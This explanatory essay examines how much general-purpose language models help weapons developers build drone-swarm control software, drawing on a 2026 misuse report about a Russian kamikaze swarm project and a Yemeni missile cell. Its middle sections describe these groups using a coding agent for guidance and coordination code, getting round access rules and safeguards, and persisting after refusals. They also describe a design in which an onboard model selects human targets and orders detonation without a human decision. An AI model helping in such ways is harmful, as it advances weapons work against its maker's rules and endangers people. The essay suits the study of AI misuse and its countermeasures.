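# Drone-swarm control software and how much general-purpose language models help state weapons programmes

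## What drone-swarm control software does, and what uplift means

Drone-swarm control software lets a group of drones share information, divide tasks and keep a safe distance from one another while one or a few people give the orders. It runs on top of each drone's autopilot. Possible civilian uses include firefighting, crop monitoring and searching for missing people. Governments also want it for their armed forces, and some run or fund weapons development that includes it. A ministry, a contractor or a public institute may carry out such a state programme.

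Engineers who write this software can now use general-purpose models, which are large language models that a company sells or releases for any use. They can also use coding agents, which are such models set up to write, run and correct code in a user's own files. People disagree about how much these tools help a state programme. Some think the help is already meaningful. Others reply that hardware, radio links and long flight testing leave little for a model to add. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since people use "swarm" for very different machines and "uplift" for very different comparisons.

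### Swarms, mass launches and light shows

Official usage of the term "drone swarm" is broad. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, applies it to as few as three drones, provided that they carry out a mission cooperatively with little human attention. The drones may follow preset flight paths, take commands from a ground station or a lead drone, or share information and coordinate among themselves.

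Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) argue in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that a large number of systems is a swarm only if the units coordinate their actions with one another and respond to a changing environment. This narrower definition is better for a question about software because it identifies the part that is hard to write. A drone swarm, then, is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another.

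A mass launch fails that test because each drone flies its own route and does not adjust when others crash. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, places most current technology between a mass launch and a true swarm, in a category called "single operator, multi-platform". One person directs many drones through software, and the drones may have some ability to react on their own, but the group has no collective intelligence. The commentary describes even Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which sent 117 partly autonomous drones against Russian bombers in 2025, as only "swarm-like".

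Drone light shows are hard to tell from swarms by eye, but their drones have no need to respond to one another. They fly preplanned motions, as GAO points out, and outdoors each drone finds its place by satellite navigation, as *SwarMer* (2023) notes in its review of earlier systems. Such shows can involve tens of thousands of drones. On 3 February 2026 the Chinese company EHang Egret flew 22,580 drones over the city of Hefei from a single computer, and only 25 failed to take off, according to BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed*. In May three other Chinese companies put 33,615 into the air at once, a record that Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists in a category without the single-computer condition.

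Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, use the light show to explain why experts talk past each other. Put a show beside a river race of 75,000 rubber ducks and a flock of starlings, and most people agree that the ducks are not a swarm and the starlings are. On the show, engineers tend to answer yes, because they look at the result. Biologists and psychologists say no, because they look at the process behind it. The difference in process has a compact mathematical form. In a show, the motion of drone $i$ depends on its own position $p_i$, its own control input $u_i$ and the clock:

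$$\dot p_i = f_i(p_i, u_i, t)$$

In a swarm, the positions of the others enter as well, with $P$ standing for all the positions together:

$$\dot p_i = f_i(P, u_i, t)$$

Footage is not always enough to tell these apart. Vega and Nowzari imagine six evenly spaced objects moving round a circle. They could be six points on one rigid wheel, six objects on fixed tracks, six simple robots that turn one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, or six robots with a controller designed to hold the circle. The recorded paths would be identical. An observer can learn more by knocking out one drone and watching its neighbours, although a central computer that quickly replans every route would produce the same reaction as real coordination among the drones.

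Their own checklist for a swarm has six conditions, and the light show fails two of them because the drones have no agency and control is not decentralised. The list is strict, and also excludes groups whose members work towards a known common goal, which is what most engineers want to build. For judging a weapons programme, it seems enough to count drones as a swarm if what happens to one changes what the others do, whether or not a ground computer is involved.

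A real swarm can also form the same picture in the sky, without a central controller. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) presents a method for drones to fill a set pattern from local information while some of them fail. A drone sends no message when it crashes, so there is no reliable count of how many are left, and any plan based on a count is out of date after the next loss. The method is modelled on the scent trails of ants. Markers fade unless a drone renews them, and a faded marker shows that its drone is gone. Flying 20,000 drones on a timetable does not show that a company can write this kind of program.

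### The layers of the software

The lowest layer of the software is the autopilot. It reads the motion sensors, adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the aircraft level, and can fly to a given point. Good autopilots are free to download. The next layer estimates where the drone is, usually from satellite signals and motion sensors and sometimes from a camera. This is nearly a solved problem for one drone in an open field, but GAO lists tracking and positioning many drones in uncontrolled surroundings among the significant remaining challenges.

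The radio network determines which drone receives whose messages, how often, and how old the contents are on arrival. Group coordination builds on this network. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of language models in drone research, divides swarm operation into task allocation, communication architecture, path planning and formation control. A perception layer turns camera images and other sensor readings into objects and distances, and it can sometimes replace the radio. For example, the controller in *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) uses only visual input to keep drones together without collisions, so the drones don't exchange positions.

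The last component is the operator interface. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of each drone in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive, so operators give orders to the group. They distinguish three terms. *Command* is what a person orders. *Control* is the architecture that distributes the tasks, for instance through one central robot or several squad leaders. *Coordination* is how the machines carry out the tasks together. They also found no general method that links the rules for individual robots to the behaviour of the group, which partly explains why swarm developers run so many simulations.

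*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) reports an early outdoor experiment in which ten drones flocked and flew in formation with no central computer. The team bought affordable open-source aircraft that could already stabilise themselves, then added its own circuit board and flocking algorithms, which had to cope with large errors, delays and a limited radio range. Swarm control software in this sense runs on top of each drone's basic flight controls, and any fault in those controls affects it. Errors can also spread from drone to drone with catastrophic results. *SwarmLab* (2020), which presents a swarm simulator, gives this danger as a reason for careful testing.

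### Coordination by averaging

One textbook rule shows both how short the coordination code can be and how much it leans on the radio. Suppose that several drones have to settle on a common height with no leader. Each drone repeatedly compares its height with the heights that its neighbours report, "neighbours" meaning the drones whose messages it receives, and moves a fraction $e$ of the way towards them:

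$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + e \sum_j (x_j - x_i)$$

Suppose three drones fly at 100, 130 and 190 metres, with radio links only between the first and second and between the second and third, and $e$ is 0.25. The first drone's neighbour is 30 m higher, so the first climbs 7.5 m. The second has one neighbour 30 m below and another 60 m above, a net difference of 30 m, so it also climbs 7.5 m. The third has a neighbour 60 m below and descends 15 m. After one round they fly at 107.5, 137.5 and 175 m. After ten rounds they are at about 137.5, 140 and 142.5 m, and they keep approaching 140 m, the average of the three starting heights, even though the first and third drones never exchange a message.

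The fraction matters. In this line of three, any $e$ above two thirds makes the drones overshoot by more each time, and the heights swing further and further apart. A programmer finds that mistake in the first minute of a simulation. Mistakes about the radio are harder to find, because the code is correct and the outcome still goes wrong:

| What happens to the link between the second and third drone | Where the three heights settle |
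|---|---|
| It works throughout | 140, 140 and 140 m |
| It fails at the start | 115, 115 and 190 m |
| It fails after one round | 122.5, 122.5 and 175 m |
| It carries messages only from the third to the second | 190, 190 and 190 m |

The last row shows the worst case. The third drone receives nothing and stays where it is while the other two keep moving towards it, so it has accidentally become the group's leader. A crash can have the same effect. If the third drone crashes and the second keeps using its last reported height, the remaining two climb to 190 m to match a drone that is no longer there. This is another silent failure, and it is why old information should fade.

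The rule takes a few lines and appears in robotics textbooks. Most of the work is in the surrounding code, which has to determine when a message is too old to use, detect links that work in only one direction, and keep two drones from colliding as they move toward agreement. A claim that a language model "wrote the swarm's coordination algorithm" could refer to the rule or to the surrounding code, which take very different amounts of work.

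### Testing, the V and the readiness scale

Developers first test their control code with software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real code runs unchanged while a simulator supplies the aircraft, the physics and the sensor readings. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) tested a swarm of ten drones this way with ArduPilot, a free autopilot. Each simulated drone ran its own copy of the autopilot, reported its state as a real one would, and registered collisions. The team repeated every configuration ten times from identical starting conditions, which is not possible outdoors.

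Hardware-in-the-loop testing comes next. The code runs on the real circuit boards, but the flight is still simulated. The program has to fit into the board's memory, finish its calculations on time and work with the quirks of real electronics. Wind, vibration and radio signals that fade behind trees are either missing or only as realistic as the models of them. Engineers speak of a simulation gap when code that works in the simulator performs worse on real machines outdoors.

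Systems engineers draw the whole process as a V. They work down the left side by breaking the requirements for the swarm into requirements for each subsystem, then for each module of code. At the bottom, they write the code and build the parts. They then work up the right side, putting the pieces back together and testing each level against the requirement opposite, starting with modules, then subsystems, then the complete swarm in the conditions it is meant for. For the averaging rule, the lowest test checks the arithmetic, and the highest checks whether thirty drones in a gusty valley end up at the same height. A fault found late in testing can send the team back to the code or parts, or to a requirement that was wrong from the start.

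The V describes the work, while the technology readiness level (TRL) describes how mature the result is. The scale runs from 1, for a basic principle that has been observed, to 9, for a system proven in actual use. The middle levels cover tests of components in a laboratory and then in more realistic surroundings, and at level 7 a prototype works in its operational environment. A single TRL can mislead for a swarm, because the autopilot and camera may each be at 9 while the combination, with new coordination code between them, has never left a workshop.

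Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both tools in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it describes accounts it banned. In one case, a small Russia-based team, probably freelancers, used a coding agent to work on software for an armed drone swarm. Anthropic placed the team's work on the V and rated each of its systems on the readiness scale. The team had run its code against simulated drones and loaded parts of it onto real boards, which Anthropic counts as hardware-in-the-loop testing. Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew.

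### Three places for a language model

The same case involves two uses of language models that are easily confused. The team used Claude to write and test code, and it was also building a small language model into the drones to choose between behaviours in flight. The subject here is the first use, in which the model is a tool for the developers and the finished product may contain no language model at all. A model on board the drone is a component of the product, which raises problems of weight, power and reliability.

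A language model can also serve as an operator's interface, and much of the published work covers this use. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes a controller that turns spoken or typed instructions into commands for uncrewed vehicles. The company says it went from concept to live trials in under nine months. The controller can use only functions the vehicle already has, such as take-off or search, and it cannot override the low-level collision safeguards. At the time of publication, BAE Systems was still planning to extend the controller to swarms.

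In a harder test of the operator's role, Iannoli and colleagues gave six models a mission in plain language and had them run the ten simulated drones from take-off to landing, without human help or writing code. With a planning tool to work out the positions, GLM 4.7 covered an area successfully in all ten runs. GPT-5.2 failed in eight, mostly because it did not land and switch off the drones at the end. In a formation task designed to provoke near-collisions, GPT-5.2 succeeded in six of ten runs and GLM 4.7 in five, while two of the six models never succeeded.

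These scores aren't evidence of how much models help weapons developers, partly because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The tasks also differ. A model directing a live mission has to get every step right the first time, including the landing. A developer's coding agent can fail forty times in an afternoon, using the error messages to revise its code, before an engineer checks the result. A model that directs drones poorly may therefore still be a great help in writing their software. Similarly, a smooth demonstration of voice control doesn't show that a model can help developers, since it may rely entirely on coordination software that people wrote years earlier.

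### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference between what a team achieves with a model and what the same team would achieve with the next best tools. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. That measure suits a company studying misuse of its own product, but a state programme would seldom have to work without AI. Its engineers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, as well as free autopilots and simulators, published flocking algorithms, and help from colleagues.

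Measured uplift depends heavily on what a model is compared with. In an invented example, a team needs twelve months to write and test a coordination layer with ordinary tools, eight months with the best open-weight model, and seven with a commercial one. Language models as a class have saved the team five months, but the commercial model has saved only one month compared with the open-weight model. The five-month figure matters to a defence ministry that wants to know how fast a rival can move, while the one-month figure matters to a company or regulator deciding whether cutting off access to the commercial model would slow anyone down. Both are valid measures of uplift, but an argument that switches between them can mislead.

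Anthropic divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. It introduces these terms in a part of its report on cyber operations, so they have to be adapted for swarm software. Speed would be the time it takes to get from a requirement to code that passes its tests. Scale would be how much work the same staff can do at once, such as how many versions of a formation controller they can write and compare. Depth, the hardest of the three to establish, would be whether the team can build something it couldn't build before, or build it to a standard it couldn't have reached.

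A model can provide a lot of one kind of uplift and none of another. If it types out the averaging rule for an engineer who knows the rule by heart, it saves an hour but adds no depth. If it helps a team of web programmers trace why a formation breaks up when messages arrive late, it could add a lot of depth. Uplift depends as much on who is asking as on what the model can do. In all four of Anthropic's cases of weapons development, the people involved already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Anthropic could see what they did with Claude, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what they would have managed without it, which no log of their conversations contains.

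## The view that general-purpose models already give weapons developers meaningful help

The argument that models already help weapons developers starts with a shortage of engineers. Few can write software that steers a weapon or coordinates a group of weapons, and a programme that lacks them moves slowly. General-purpose models now do part of that work, and weapons developers have begun to use them, even where the companies that make the models forbid it. A programme benefits if it can finish this work faster or with fewer people.

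Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in an interview for Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models had become more capable. If someone had wanted to improve a drone or a missile's software a year earlier, he said, "the models just wouldn't be as good at that task as they are now". In its discussion of hacking, Anthropic also claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026) extends this claim to weapons and concludes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "clearly helped advance" a Russian swarm project. Writing in the defence press, Trevithick treats the cases as a sign of what is coming in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans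 And Develop Missiles* (2026).

The arguments for this view all rely on the same evidence, Anthropic's report on misuse, published on 10 September 2026. About eighteen pages of it cover six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them people used Claude to develop weapons software, and in the other two they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence. Only one of the six groups was building a drone swarm.

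### The Russian swarm project

Anthropic labels this group GTG-27005. Its members called their project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May 2026. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped by August, so the company could have watched the weapons work for at most three and a half months.

The team wanted a swarm of first-person-view kamikaze drones that would need no pilot. Normally, a pilot flies such a drone into its target by watching video from an onboard camera. Claude Code wrote and tested the code and saved it in the team's project files. Two of the components that Anthropic lists are swarm control software in the narrow sense. One was a shared memory for the swarm, presumably a record of information the drones share. The other was coordination logic meant to tolerate faults, which is part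 of the laborious code that surrounds a simple coordination rule.

The remaining components would have made the swarm a weapon. The small onboard language model was to choose between attacking, observing and flying home. Other software would use a camera to guide a drone in its final approach and give the order to detonate. The team also worked on modules to locate enemy drone operators and detect sounds, and on low-level code for programmable chips. According to Anthropic, the design let the onboard model select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish friendly from enemy equipment, and repeatedly used one point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

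Some of this effort had little to do with Claude. The team rented a server with graphics processors to train its models, collected the footage itself, and had its own simulator for software-in-the-loop testing. Anthropic also saw it load firmware onto development boards, set up small single-board computers and connect a simulation over a mesh network, in which each node relays the others' messages. If that mesh ran between physical boards, the coordination code had to handle some real delays and lost messages, unlike in a pure simulation. According to Tom's Hardware, it is unclear whether the team ever tested in the field.

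It is uncertain whether this was part of a state programme. Anthropic judged the group to be a small team of specialised freelancers doing both civilian and military work, not a Russian state entity. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. It also saw ties to a regional university with a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The members said they had funding from the Ministry of Defence, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify any of these claims. The Insider (2026), a news outlet that covers Russia, describes the foundation as a defence research body sometimes compared to the American agency DARPA.

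A government that pays freelance programmers to build a weapon is still running a state programme. But a small team may exaggerate its backing to win contracts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, met a related problem in a Russian influence operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. The operators' internal reports described activities that OpenAI could not always corroborate, and the operators asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. The swarm case is good evidence that skilled people in Russia tried to build such software with a model, but much weaker evidence about what the Russian state gained.

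### The rocket cell in northern Yemen

The other case supporters cite fits the argument about labour better, though it involves no swarm. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen, which it labels GTG-87001, with three programmes: a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to develop guidance, navigation and control software, which works out where a vehicle is and keeps it stable and on course.

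The cell ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. The work included fitting an open-source autopilot to a flight computer, writing and tuning control software, and running a flight simulation. This is mostly the autopilot layer of drone software. The work led to a launch, which makes the help easier to judge.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, but it has evidence that they had already built a simulation toolkit. The toolkit runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, so they will still have it after the ban on their accounts.

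The link to a government is unclear here too. The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* notes that the Houthis, an armed movement aligned with Iran, control most of northern Yemen, but that Anthropic does not say whether the cell belonged to them.

The press has not always kept these distinctions. Mint ran the headline *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research*, but none of Anthropic's six weapons cases was in Iran, and the article itself says that Anthropic found no link between the Russian swarm developers and the state.

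### Whether engineers were the scarce part

It seems plausible that a cell in Yemen would struggle to hire people who write guidance software, but Anthropic's evidence for this is indirect. The cell's members repeatedly used Claude for three jobs that an ordinary firm would give to employees. There is no staff list to show that those jobs would have gone unfilled without Claude.

A hacking case in the same report is better evidence that a state will go to some trouble to get drone software. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Reuters. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days reverse-engineering the system. The theft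 suggests that such software is hard to write, or at least slower to write than to steal. It also complicates the argument for uplift, because a state would have to compare a model with the next best tools, and stolen code is one of them. The group used AI throughout its hacking operations, so a model may have helped Russia get drone software by assisting the theft rather than by writing the code.

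Critics can point out that the developers in all four of Anthropic's cases already had the expertise and the hardware. On this reading, they had done the hard part before they used Claude, and the model made the remaining work easier.

Supporters of this view reply that help with software should matter most in this situation. Someone with a rocket and a workshop but no control engineer may lack only guidance code, which would be of little use to someone without a rocket. Supporters can accept everything Anthropic says about the actors' expertise and still hold that the model supplied what the actors lacked.

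That reply is fairly convincing for Yemen, if the cell really had no software engineers. It is less convincing for the Russian team, whose members already did freelance work and had skills in hardware and in training models. Claude probably helped them write more code in the same number of weeks. It may also have let a few people cover subjects that normally need separate specialists, from image recognition to chip programming, which could be very useful to a small team. But these benefits differ from replacing an engineer whom nobody could find, so the two cases shouldn't be counted as evidence of the same shortage.

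### How much of the work the models did

Klein compares the models of 2025 with those of 2026. It is easy to believe that models improved, and Anthropic also reports steady progress on its own simulated weapons tasks. Klein's remark supports the claim that models can now do such work, but it doesn't show how much a given team needed their help.

Supporters argue that the cases understate the help. According to Anthropic, the weapons developers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more capable Fable or Mythos. If the less capable models were worth using, better ones should be worth more. This is right about what the models can do, but weapons developers may not be able to get that help, since a company may guard its strongest models more closely. It is also not obvious that the strongest model would make much difference to a team whose immediate problem is a faulty board.

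The word "built" is also ambiguous. Anthropic says that the Russian team used Claude to build its coordination logic and shared memory, but "built" could describe a module that keeps working through a thousand simulated crashes or one that only compiles. Anthropic's readiness ratings are more useful than a list of components, but they come from the company that watched the sessions. To judge the coordination logic, an engineer would want to know how many simulated drones flew, how many the team removed in mid-flight, and whether the rest finished the task. Anthropic's description of the case doesn't include these details.

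### What the choice to use a model reveals

Supporters of this view infer that the models help weapons developers from the developers' choices, much as economists often infer what people value from what they choose. The Russian team and the Yemeni cell could have used other tools, but they chose Claude and kept using it for demanding work. Both groups also got round Anthropic's access rules and some of its safeguards, which is trouble people seldom take for a tool that doesn't help them.

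How much this should move a sceptic depends on how likely the same behaviour would be if the help were small. A coding agent costs little compared with an engineer's salary, so a team might well use one that saves it a few hours a week. The percentages below are invented, and each row assumes a reader who starts with even odds between "the help is large" and "the help is small".

| What an observer sees | Chance of seeing it if the help is large | Chance if the help is small | Probability of large help afterwards |
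|---|---|---|---|
| The team uses a model | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| The team persists after many refusals | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Its first field test fails | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. On these numbers, use alone hardly changes the odds that models give meaningful help, because almost everyone who writes software might try one. Continued use despite refusals is stronger evidence. Anthropic says that its safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests and the cell carried on, which suggests that its members thought the remaining answers were worth having. The failed launch is weak evidence either way, because new rockets often fail regardless of who wrote the software.

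Someone could reasonably put the probability of persistence under small help at 40%, because trying again takes little effort too, and the probability of large help would then fall from 75% to 60%. Whatever the percentages, Anthropic sees only the people who use Claude. A team that tried it, found it useless and went back to its old tools would leave a short, unremarkable record, and a team that never needed it would leave none. Anthropic also says that it selected the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse. The cases are evidence that some weapons developers find a model worth using, but they can't be used to estimate what share do.

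### From use to gain

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that the Yemeni cell used Claude to the claim that it gained from doing so. No comparison is available with a similar cell that worked on the same rocket without Claude. The phrase "in place of human software engineers" implies that people would otherwise have had to do the work, but it could describe a cell that had no such engineers and would have been stuck, one that had a couple and gave them other work, or one that would have used another company's model. Anthropic says that its view of the cell's overall programme was limited, so it may not know which of these is true.

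Developers could plausibly use another model instead of Claude. In one of its biology cases, Anthropic found that a platform serving researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and a China-based developer of military software ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Both examples show that users who care about a task look for a substitute, but neither shows that the substitute was as good. If substitutes work nearly as well, the cases are better evidence about language models in general than about Claude.

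The report has one case where a state plainly received a product. Anthropic describes one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who did most of the engineering with Claude on a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It runs on local models in the client's own buildings, so the ban on the subscriber's account did not affect it. Anthropic has no comparison for this case either, but the scale of the work makes large uplift easier to believe, since one person would not normally deliver a national interception system.

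The Malian surveillance platform supports the claim that a model can stand in for a software team on a state project. It is much weaker evidence that a model would advance a swarm programme by a similar amount, because the software team does only part of the work in such a programme. Surveillance software is finished when it runs on a server, and its developer can correct it while it is in use, whereas swarm software has to work on drones in flight.

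Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). If the same is true of weapons, models would lower the cost of work that programmes already meant to do. That could still be meaningful help, because a programme that can afford to try five versions of a formation controller instead of one is better off, even if it never attempts anything new.

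The cases support the claim that weapons developers used a general-purpose model for particular tasks in real engineering work and found it useful enough to keep using. Tom's Hardware goes further, saying that Claude Code clearly helped advance the swarm project. This is probably true in the sense that the project contained more code in August than in May. Whether the project was closer to a swarm that works outdoors depends on the quality of that code and on the work the team still had to do.

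### Relying on one company's account

All of this assumes that Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic points out that in the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. Several laboratories can examine the same piece of a missile, but Anthropic, which sells Claude, holds the records of private sessions with it, and outsiders have to take the company's summary on trust.

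Anthropic has faced this complaint before. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against around thirty organisations. According to The Insider's summary, 80 to 90% of the activity needed no human. The Stack, a technology news site, collected reactions from security specialists, many of them scornful. One consultant complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a web domain or a file's digital fingerprint, that others can use to search their own networks for the same attacker. Another, who writes as djnn, objected that little of the information was verifiable. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

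The Stack also recalls that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws in source code. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, looked at the example and pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair. Opus has changed a great deal since then, so the episode is not evidence of whether today's model can write drone software. But Heelan could check the company's claim because the example was public, and no outsider has been able to check the swarm code in the same way.

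The critics quoted by The Stack produced no evidence that the 2025 campaign had not taken place. Anthropic was also not the only source for the claim that China-linked groups were using language models in attacks. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity had reported, with technical indicators, that a different China-linked group was doing so. Anthropic's 2026 report is better documented than its predecessor. It lists indicators of compromise for several hacking cases and notes that Microsoft had published a report in July on the Russian espionage group's method of theft.

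But those improvements are in the hacking chapters. The weapons cases include diagrams, maturity ratings and descriptions, but no evidence that an outsider could look up. This may be partly unavoidable, because software developed in private leaves no trace on a victim's network, and publishing the code to prove that it exists would make it available to everyone.

Anthropic's motive is harder to weigh. LeCun charged that alarming reports serve a company that wants strict rules for its rivals. A report full of dangerous uses also advertises what the product can do. Anthropic has a public position to defend on this subject, too. Mint reports that the Pentagon suspended work with the company after it refused to allow Claude in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But the 2026 report is also awkward for Anthropic, which concedes that weapons developers in places where it does not offer its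 service used its product, in one case up to a live launch, and that its safeguards let part of their work through.

It seems unlikely that Anthropic invented either group. Any exaggeration is more likely to be in how it interprets the sessions than in the dates and lists of components. Much of the case for uplift depends on one such interpretation, the phrase "in place of human software engineers". The most reliable parts of the account are probably those that make the company look less powerful or less safe, such as the failed launch, the unverified funding and the requests that got through.

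There was still little outside confirmation late in 2026. The Insider and The Next Web repeat Anthropic's findings on the swarm without adding evidence. The Russian embassy in Washington did not answer questions about the allegations, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report, according to The Straits Times.

Other AI companies are the most likely source of independent evidence, because they hold their own records. Anthropic says that where it found the weapons developers active on other companies' platforms, it shared its findings with those companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Google's threat reports that autumn were mainly about hacking, judging by Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026)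 and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, which opens with attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents. Neither the OpenAI report nor the Google tracker corroborates the Russian or the Yemeni case. This does not show that only Claude attracts weapons developers, since a company can publish on one kind of misuse and not another.

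Google's findings on hacking offer a loose comparison. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly still exploiting known weaknesses, only much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Klein said something close to this about surveillance. The two companies are competitors and see different users, but both report that the gain in their best-documented fields lies in speed and scale. So far, only one such company has reported on weapons software.

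### New classifiers and rules

Anthropic responded to the cases by banning the accounts and tightening its controls. It launched new classifiers, automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs, to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November, draws on misuse in weapons development that the company had seen over the year. The new wording explicitly covers guidance and control software, the components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026).

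Good classifiers would reduce what Claude adds to a weapons project, but they would do less to reduce what language models in general add, as long as a blocked user can turn to another model. Swarm software is especially hard to classify because code that keeps twenty drones in formation when three drop out looks the same whether the drones carry explosives or are searching for a missing hiker. Warhead-aiming code is easy to recognise if the user describes it honestly. A filter strict enough to stop the Russian team's coordination logic would also stop a good deal of civilian robotics, while a looser one would catch the guidance and detonation code but miss the coordination logic.

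## The view that hardware, radio links and field testing leave little for a model to add

Formation code looks the same in a rescue project and in a weapon because both draw on rules that have been public for decades. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, published the best-known set in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each simulated bird keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near the middle of the group. Students now program versions of these rules as an exercise, and by 2014 ten drones had flocked outdoors without a central computer. If armed forces had lacked only these rules, working drone swarms would have been common years ago.

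One argument that language models add little is that rich governments have long had both the rules for controlling swarms and the engineers, yet still have very few swarms that work outside a demonstration. On this view, something else must be holding them back. The usual candidates are radio links that survive interference, reliable parts in large numbers, drones of different makes that can work together, data from real battles, and a great many test flights. A language model produces text and code, so it would have little to contribute.

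A trial on Salisbury Plain in June 2026 fits this view. British, American and Australian soldiers had drones divide up an area, scan it and send back pictures. "We're using a pretty simple AI software," Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Smith's remark is weak evidence by itself, since software that is simple to use can be very hard to write. But according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, the biggest achievement was a system that let the three countries' swarms share data, which suggests that much of the effort went into connecting systems that already existed.

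### What a demonstration leaves out

Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that microchips, processors and battlefield data are all available, "but none of it has really come together yet". The drones in a swarm have to share data about their own condition, their flight and any change on the ground, and maintain contact with the people who launched them. This requires secure communication, which the enemy will try to disrupt in a war.

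Mike Studeman, a retired rear admiral who commanded the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that true swarms in complex combat were "probably a bridge too far today". He said drones meet events that nobody planned for at launch and that their software may not cover. The site contrasts this with a 2022 test in China, in which a group of drones found its way through a bamboo forest. That was a real achievement, but flying among stationary bamboo doesn't show how a swarm would cope with an enemy that moves and jams radios.

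Neither man was discussing language models. Their remarks support the claim that swarms are hard to field, but don't by themselves show that a model would add little. Studeman also expects swarms to be used in battle soon.

The need for reliable parts grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose that each drone has a 95% chance of finishing a mission without a fault, and that faults strike independently. The chance that all $n$ drones finish is then

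$$0.95^n$$

which is 86% for three drones, 66% for eight, 28% for 25 and less than 1% for a hundred. A company that demonstrates three drones will usually have a good day. A unit that launches a hundred should expect to lose about five, every time, before an enemy does anything. Better parts would help, but someone has to make them in quantity. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

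Computing power on the drone has been a limit too. RUSI starts its history with experiments at MIT in 2006, which took weeks to plan and relied on a computer on the ground. In 2015 researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, but the drones still could not do much of their own processing. That changed after the chip company Nvidia released a small, powerful module the same year. In this account, further refining the flocking rules could not have made the same difference. By late 2016 the module was part of a demonstration with 100 small Perdix drones, launched from the air.

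The most striking fact for the sceptics is that, about nine years after 100 drones flew together, the best-known swarm software in combat typically controlled three.

### Numbers flown and numbers claimed

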